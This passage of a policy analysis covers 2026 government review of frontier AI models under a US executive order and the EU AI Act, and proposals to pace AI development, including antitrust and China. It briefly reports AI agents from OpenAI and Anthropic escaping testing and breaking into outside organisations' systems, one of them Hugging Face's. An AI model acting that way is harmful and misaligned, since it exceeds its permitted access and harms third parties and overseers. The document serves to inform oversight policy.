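The government's share of the delay is also uncertain. If OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the gap since its previous launch would have been 52 days instead of 65. OpenAI had already expected it might have to stagger the release. The month of talks could also have delayed the preview.

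### A framework to replace the bargaining

President Trump had already ordered a more regular procedure on 2 June. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects sensitive government systems, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies and then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government helps choose.

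The order says it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. But it leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so the Commerce Department could still impose export controls on a model after its review. A summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order "voluntary in form" but says it builds significant institutions. Adam Conner goes further in the title of a Lawfare article, calling the result a "de facto" licensing system.

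The government's 30 days come before the limited preview, so the two periods add together. A full review followed by a 13-day preview, the length of GPT-5.6's, would take 43 days. OpenAI's median gap between launches in 2026, counting GPT-6 Astra, was 37 days. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans.

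How much delay government review adds depends on when it starts. Suppose a developer's own review takes 35 days and the government's takes 30. If both start on the same day, the government's review adds no delay. If officials start only after the developer has finished, the two reviews take 65 days. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Submitting later makes the results more relevant to what customers will get, but leaves less time for the two reviews to overlap.

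Axios' sources also said that developers would have to limit employees' access during the review, keep the model in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who used it. A government review could therefore delay internal deployment as well as release. If those limits kept researchers from using a new model for the full 30 days, the wait would be more than twice the 14 days Anthropic later set for itself. The limits are the part of the framework most likely to slow capabilities development, although their purpose seems to be security.

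The framework covers only closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, and it doesn't clearly define either condition. Excluding open-weight models is odd for a pre-release review, since nobody can withdraw them after release.

### Which later models went through it?

The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, and it briefed companies on 4 August. It did not plan to publish the text and had not done so by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. The NSA's deputy director discussed the programme in August but did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

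GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was an obvious candidate for review. A full 30-day review would have had to begin by 4 August, the day of the White House briefing, though a shorter one would also fit the framework. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme got Astra before other customers, an order that resembled the government's plan. But OpenAI was also short of chips and had its own reasons for caution, so the resemblance isn't evidence that the government had asked for that order.

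It is also unclear whether government review changed the dates of the November releases. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol Critical in cybersecurity, according to their system card (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Both would probably qualify for review if the NSA's threshold is similar to OpenAI's, but the NSA's threshold is classified. Anthropic still took applications for Mythos through its own verification programmes (Anthropic, 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

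Known delays since August have had other explanations. OpenAI slowed Astra because of its own capability tests and dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own alignment tests. The framework may have shaped either release privately, or it may have changed little. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. CAISI had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, before the order, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

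The secrecy could also distort competition. Companies that officials have briefed can plan for the review, while others must decide whether to join without knowing the terms. Nolan (2026) reports that critics worry the government may be quietly giving some developers a head start (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

### Europe reviews models after release

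The EU's AI Act does not generally require developers to get approval before launching a general-purpose model. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

Some duties begin earlier. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the conditions for "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so a developer may have to notify the Commission before training ends. It must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties don't require the developer to get the Commission's permission before launch.

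The main legal dispute is about models that haven't reached the market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale or into use. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems. Their argument would be easiest to defend for the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

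There are two counterarguments. First, the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside another company's servers is operating in those conditions. However, the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside a laboratory, which doesn't really describe an escape. Second, the duty to manage systemic risk covers a model's whole life, which begins at the start of its main pretraining run under Commission guidelines. This argument is stronger for a model that the developer later sells than for one it keeps.

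The Commission may soon have to take a position. By mid-October it had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as soon as that month. If the Commission wins this argument, its powers could cover testing before a model is sold, which is when the worst incidents of 2026 happened. Otherwise, it may have to wait for the sale before it can do much about how the developer tested the model.

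### What a repeatable process would need

| | US framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | Sale in the EU, with extra duties for systemic risk |
| Deadline | Up to 30 days of government access | No waiting period before release |
| Criteria | Classified tests and an unpublished framework | Public law with some broad terms |
| Testers | The NSA and other agencies | The Commission and experts it appoints |
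| Protection of secrets | Confidentiality rules, secure storage and access logs | A legal duty of confidentiality |
| Appeal | No enforceable rights | EU courts |

A developer has to know in advance whether its model needs review. The EU's compute threshold is easy to check, but compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. A test of hacking ability measures the danger more directly, but if the threshold is classified, a developer can find out only by asking the government. A workable compromise would be to publish a warning level somewhat below the classified threshold and require every developer whose model reaches it to contact the government. Cheaper models would need the same test, since they can be as capable as older flagship models.

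The order caps the government's access at 30 days but has no rule for what happens if testing is unfinished by then. If the developer may release the model anyway, officials have to raise any objection before the deadline. If the developer must keep waiting, an understaffed agency could block a release by not replying. I think release should be the default, with one extension of fixed length when testers have found a specific problem and need to check the fix.

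A review deadline is realistic only if there are enough testers to meet it. Segreto's count for 2025 averages one flagship release every 14 days across seven developers. If each review took 30 days, officials would have about two models under review at any time (30 ÷ 14). At Keenable's more recent rate of one frontier model every four days, they would have seven or eight, although a narrow definition of covered models would exclude many of those.

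The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, because developers could train models on them and attackers could learn from them. But it doesn't need to hide its criteria, meaning the kinds of ability it tests for and the consequences of a high score. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, warns that classification lets officials widen or narrow the review without public notice. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that decisions should rest on verifiable evidence instead of trust in institutions.

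The process also needs a standard for problems that people find after release. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others after the Fable case. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could discover it. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability. An independent tester would have to confirm such a score, because the developer benefits from a low one.

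The NSA is qualified to test models because it knows a great deal about breaking into computers. But it also collects foreign intelligence, so it has its own reasons to want early access to models that can find unknown flaws. A civilian body such as CAISI could share responsibility for the result and check that the findings reach the people who can fix the flaws. Axios' sources said officials from various parts of the administration would carry out the review, which brings in more expertise but makes it less clear who is responsible for a late decision.

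An unreleased model is valuable to thieves and rivals, and every extra copy gives them another place to steal it from. The executive order requires protections against leaks, insider threats and misuse of intellectual property. For many tests, officials could use the model on the developer's servers without receiving its weights. They would also need access to versions with fewer safeguards, or they would learn only what the safeguards block.

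*Appeal.* The order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court. Companies also have little recourse against export controls, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the usual judicial review of government agencies. And a developer can't wait months for a court to rule on a model it will replace within weeks. An independent technical panel that had to answer within, say, seven days would be more useful, with a court available for legal disputes.

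A voluntary process can include most of this, but it can't make a developer take part. Some proposed laws would require every developer to do so.

### Do defenders lose from waiting?

OpenAI's main objection to the June preview was that it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. Whether this objection is right depends on what tools attackers already have. Suppose that, with a new model, attackers need five days to find and use a flaw, while the company responsible for the software needs 20 days to find and fix it. If both get the model on the same day, the software is exposed for 15 days. If the company gets it 13 days earlier through a preview, the exposure falls to two days.

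A company left out of the preview is still exposed for 15 days, but the exposure starts 13 days later. It is worse off if attackers already have an equally good model from elsewhere. They can then use the flaw from day five, while the company doesn't get the new model until day 13 and finishes its fix on day 33. That leaves it exposed for 28 days, compared with 15 if everyone had received the model at once.

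OpenAI's complaint is therefore strongest when similar tools are already available, as seems to have been true of Fable 5. By Anthropic's account, older models could do everything in the Amazon report, yet for two weeks even approved defenders couldn't use Mythos 5. The case for waiting is much stronger when a model has abilities that nobody else offers. Astra found two unreported flaws during a single test, and OpenAI itself chose to limit access to its strongest hacking abilities.

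Who is in the preview also matters. One large software maker can fix a flaw for millions of customers, so a list of 20 companies could protect far more than 20 organisations. But those fixes don't help a hospital that runs its own unusual software. The executive order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. In August, it was still unclear how the government would choose trusted partners, or whether any foreign government would qualify.

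## Could all developers be held to a common pace?

By early December 2026, no law or agreement limited how fast any developer could improve its models. Six companies had signed a voluntary accord on safety checks, and Amodei wanted Congress to limit speed as well. The main obstacles are antitrust law, the lack of a limit that would be hard to evade, and competition from China, whose models are close enough behind that American companies can't slow down for long without losing their lead.

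### From an employee letter to Amodei's plan

In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay about AI speeding up AI research, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause for a time if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. OpenAI argued in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published the same month, that democratic governments should decide the pace, rather than any single lab.

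On 28 July, employees of several developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The letter had 1,224 signatures at first and more than 1,300 a week later, when a member of Congress endorsed it (Gottheimer (2026), in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*).

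The open letter's signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown, not begin one. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks so many people could sign because they didn't have to agree on when to slow down, or even whether it would ever be necessary. By a count he quotes, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, as did 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff, so the letter doesn't show what most employees think. But it had unusually senior support, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Hardly anyone from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, seems to have signed.

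By September, some people wanted more than preparation. On 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on developers to coordinate their pace (New York State Assembly, 2026). Amodei published his three-step plan on 12 September.

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
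2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

In January, Amodei still considered a slowdown essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless, according to Puel (2026) in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. He says he also saw little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently by themselves, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers by studying them. He thinks researchers could now use an extra year or two to reduce the risks greatly.

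Altman backed the plan within a day. He accepted that putting safety first would have drawbacks but thought it was still worth doing, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably.

Agreeing on details was harder. In October Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The publication expected OpenAI to have difficulty pacing the technology at all, let alone getting every frontier developer to agree on a method. By December OpenAI was proposing shared capability thresholds.

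### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads of the leading AI companies met President Trump at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

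The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It deals with how companies check their work rather than how fast they do it, so a company could honour all four layers while developing models faster than before. Basu sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

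The signatories disagreed about what came next. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The accord allows for future laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

### Five principles and a leaked bill

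Amodei's November essay turned his plan into five principles for legislation. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes each one. Anthropic already followed a weaker or voluntary version of most of them.

| Principle | What a law would require | Anthropic's practice by December |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment each time a developer starts training a frontier model or deploys one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Periodic public risk reports |
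| Testing and auditing | Tests by government agencies or by outside bodies they license | Voluntary tests by governments and outside groups |
| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access at every frontier developer | Access for METR, SecureBio and Accenture |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | Possibly a wait before a much stronger model may help build later ones | A 14-day wait |
| Pacing | A limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry | A delay of at least six weeks to one pretraining run |

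The second principle would give the US government much more power than it had in 2026. Officials could block internal training and deployment as well as releases, if the risk to the public was unacceptable and they followed a defined procedure. The EU, by contrast, can do little until a model goes on sale.

Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that following the law shouldn't protect a company from being sued for harm it causes through carelessness.

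These principles are tougher than a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Politico published the bill on 16 October, and The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not have needed a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

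The court test matters most because, before a release, officials may have strong evidence that a model can do something dangerous but will rarely be able to prove that a catastrophe is imminent. A judge might also take longer to decide than the developer takes to launch the model. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei was asking for licensed testers, an administrative power to block models, and freedom for states. Anthropic's next draft will show whether the company has changed its position.

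Other proposals were already circulating, including the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, had drafted by early June (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

### What could a law limit?

Holding all developers to a common pace would require a way to measure it. The most obvious candidates are training compute, capability gains, the use of AI in AI research, and release dates.

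| Limit on | How to measure it | How a developer could comply and still speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Number of chips, their speed and hours of use | Move compute into experiments, RL or generating data; get more from each operation |
| Capability gains | Benchmark scores | Submit a weaker version, or prompt the model badly |
| AI's use in AI research | Logs of who used which model, and for what | Call the research product work; advance in steps too small to count |
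| Release dates | Public announcements | Keep using stronger models internally |

Compute is the easiest to measure, and the EU already uses it to decide which models carry extra duties. But a limit on final training runs would miss most of the compute used in development, since those runs accounted for less than 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Training methods also improve. If they became twice as efficient every year, a developer at the limit could train a model next year that would have needed twice the compute this year. Capping a company's total compute would cover the rest of its R&D but wouldn't account for more efficient training, and it would make safety testing compete with research for a fixed supply of chips.

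A limit on capability gains would more directly address what people are worried about. Suppose the law allowed seven points a year on Epoch's index, half the current rate. Developers would then want low scores, which are much easier to fake than high ones. They could also dispute the measurement. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the data, so a company accused of going twice as fast as allowed could probably cite a credible analysis showing that it had hardly sped up.

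The third candidate is a waiting period before a new model can help build its successors. A wait limits how many times a year the cycle of self-improvement can repeat. Suppose AI becomes so good at research that a developer can build each generation in 30 days. Without a wait, the developer could build about 12 generations a year, each with help from the one before. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 120 days and allow about three. Even if building a model took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only four generations a year and a 60-day wait only six, while Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26.

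However, a waiting period doesn't limit how much better each generation can be, and Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". If "significantly" meant three points on Epoch's index, a developer could make five improvements of 2.8 points each, gain 14 points in a year and never have to wait. The law would need to apply the threshold to the total gain since the last model that had to wait. Inspectors would also have to decide whether an engineer who used the new model to speed up a coding tool was improving a product or the next training run.

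Even so, a waiting period looks like the most practical of these limits, because it is least burdensome when the danger is smallest. Release dates are easier to check, but limiting them would not restrict developers' internal use of their models.

### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

Companies can each decide to slow down, but an agreement between them to do so may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever the reason, and agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could put a coordinated pause in this category.

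A safety defence might not work either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument. Courts might be more sympathetic about AI, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders, but companies can't count on that.

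The legal risk depends on the design of the pause. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure, the risk is small. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, who tests the models and triggers the pauses, are riskier but easier to defend than a direct pact. Felstead points out that the commitments, notifications and penalties for cheating that make a pause work also prove that the companies had an agreement.

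The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's essay. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (which the suit calls SpaceXAI) on behalf of all such subscribers. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, and that this made subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their evidence includes the employees' letter and the chief executives' public support for Amodei's proposals.

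That evidence looks weak. Several executives praising the same essay is not obviously an agreement, and the employees were asking the government to act. The plaintiffs accept that companies may slow down individually or ask Congress for an exemption. But even a weak antitrust case can take years, and a company that loses can owe three times the damage it caused.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, are considering new guidance on collaboration between competitors. They could use it to explain when they would weigh the benefits of a pause instead of treating it as automatically illegal. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue, so guidance wouldn't have prevented the subscribers' case. A law requiring every developer to slow down would remove most of the antitrust risk, because developers would be complying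 with the law rather than conspiring with each other.

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. By October the companies were asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, and the administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

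### Who would check?

Embedded evaluators are the main answer so far. They could use training schedules, computing records and access logs, which outsiders never see, to check whether a developer had postponed a training run or kept a new model out of its research.

Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent, but Karpf points out that bank supervision has the force of law behind it. Karpf thinks voluntary evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed. He also cites the writer SE Gyges's criticism that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it.

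METR has published findings that Anthropic would not have welcomed, including criticism of the company's risk report. But Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment of the company's research speed showed that Karpf's point about authority is correct. The METR team for that assessment was also tiny compared with Anthropic, which has more than 5,000 employees.

Amodei's third principle would partly address this by making access compulsory. The law would also have to specify who chooses and pays the evaluators. If a regulator appointed them and charged developers a fee to cover their salaries, a company couldn't dismiss an evaluator it disliked or hire a more lenient one.

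A common pace also requires somebody to compare the companies. An evaluator inside Anthropic can't tell Anthropic whether OpenAI is keeping its promises. Without that knowledge, each company still has the same incentive to cheat as in the two-developer game. Evaluators could send their findings to a public body, which would announce only whether each developer had complied. That would protect trade secrets and reveal less to rivals about how close they are to each other.

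### Developers who haven't joined, and open-weight models

Amodei warned in November that one company refusing to cooperate is enough to endanger everyone, and the White House Accord's six signatories don't make up the whole industry. Microsoft has agreed to let the US government test its models but hasn't signed the accord, and neither has any Chinese or European developer. A national law would bind American companies whether or not they agreed.

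Open-weight models are harder to control. A law can require a developer to test a model, or wait, before publishing the weights. After that, anyone can use the model for AI research on their own computers, without on-site evaluators or logs sent to a regulator. A waiting period would then bind only developers that were careful enough to keep their models on their own servers.

Banning open-weight models would remove this loophole but do a lot of harm, since many businesses and researchers depend on them. Anthropic says it has never called for a ban, as Willison notes, but it does want a crackdown on large-scale distillation. If the leading companies' models improve more slowly, open-weight developers that learn from those models will also slow down, though developers that make their own advances won't. As long as open-weight models stay some way behind the frontier, a law could set its limits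 by capability and leave most of them unrestricted.

### China

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the usual objection in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

A rough calculation shows how much room American developers have to slow down. Amodei puts the leading American companies at most 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Suppose that models become dangerous at 14 points above today's best American model on Epoch's index. American developers would reach that level in one year at the current pace of 14 points a year, or in two years at half that pace. A Chinese developer that is six months behind today is seven points back, so at the full pace it would reach that level in a year and a half. One that is 12 months behind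 would take two years, the same as the Americans at half pace.

If China doesn't slow down, the democracies can gain about as much time as their lead, which is 6 to 12 months at best. That is less than the "year or two" Amodei hopes for. Gaining that much would require China to slow down too, or the lead to grow.

Amodei proposes to work on both. He wants stricter export controls on chips and the machines that make them, an end to China's remote use of foreign data centres, better protection of model weights, and action against distillation. Anthropic has argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and that their main task is to avoid wasting it. If Chinese developers depend heavily on American chips and models, these measures would slow them, and the calculation above is too pessimistic.

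The two halves of the policy conflict, though. China has little reason to accept limits on its AI from a country that is trying to cut off its supply of chips, and it may suspect that any agreement is meant to keep it behind. Checking compliance would also be difficult, because each government would have to let foreigners inspect data centres that it uses for military work.

Smaller agreements need less trust. Amodei welcomed White House steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline doesn't limit anyone's pace, but both governments would benefit from knowing when an attack came from a runaway agent rather than the other side. Bessent's argument also assumes that whoever builds the strongest AI can control it. If neither country can, building it first is no advantage, and both have a reason to slow down even without goodwill.

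### Objections and replies

Karpf objects to company leaders designing their own regulation. He argues that each part of the plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company will revise any part that gets in its way. He would prefer the government to use its existing powers, and cites former FTC head Lina Khan, who thinks the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

Amodei has since written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and his November principles would let the government overrule Anthropic. This partly answers the objection, but companies can ask for different things in private than they do in essays, as the leaked bill showed. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, made a similar complaint about OpenAI, citing its efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. It makes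 sense to use the companies' technical knowledge and judge them by the bills they support.

Ferguson worries that regulation will protect the companies that are already ahead. This criticism is fair for some of the proposals. Licensed testing and embedded evaluators cost roughly the same for a small developer as for a large one, so they burden the small one more. A limit on the speed of the frontier instead holds back the leaders and lets others catch up. Congress could reduce the problem by applying the costly rules only to the most capable models and by refusing the companies a general antitrust exemption, which Felstead also opposes.

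Slowing down would also hurt people who would have benefited sooner. Amodei is well aware of this, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If developers took two years to do what would have taken one, a treatment that depended on the final model could arrive a year late. Whether that delay is justified depends on the size of the danger, which is disputed. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan find evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but think it much less clear how far this would speed up capabilities or create severe risks. They recommend preparing now, which would have little downside if the danger turned out to be small.

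Others think pacing is far too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, criticised the employees' letter line by line. He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close it immediately. He also doubts that security measures could restrain AI once it was seriously improving itself. Some people inside the companies are nearly as worried. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

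Mowshowitz shares many of these fears but defends the letter, because a stronger one would have had fewer and less important signatories. Governments would also need ways to measure and verify progress before they could enforce a complete halt, so the work the employees asked for also helps Soares's side. This defense is weaker if preparation takes years. Pachocki wrote in September that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer".

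Whether a pacing law is too weak depends on the limit it sets. A limit of 13 points a year on Epoch's index would change almost nothing, while a limit of three points would make what is now a year's progress take more than four years.

### What was in force by December 2026

| Measure | Who had adopted it | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, and OpenAI as a pilot | No |
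| White House Accord | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia | No |
| Wait before using a new model in AI research | Anthropic, for 14 days | No |
| Shared capability thresholds | Nobody; OpenAI had proposed them | No |
| State AI safety laws | Three states whose lawmakers also asked developers to coordinate | Yes |
| Antitrust exemption for pacing | Nobody | No |
| Federal limit on the pace of AI | Nobody | No |
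| US–China incident hotline | The White House had taken steps towards one | No |

The next chance to change this comes in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. A spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, said the party would make AI a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University, one of the experts Stanton interviewed, expects the Trump administration to veto anything that passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. But Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan, whom Stanton also interviewed, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to work with Democrats because they have seen the consequences of doing nothing.
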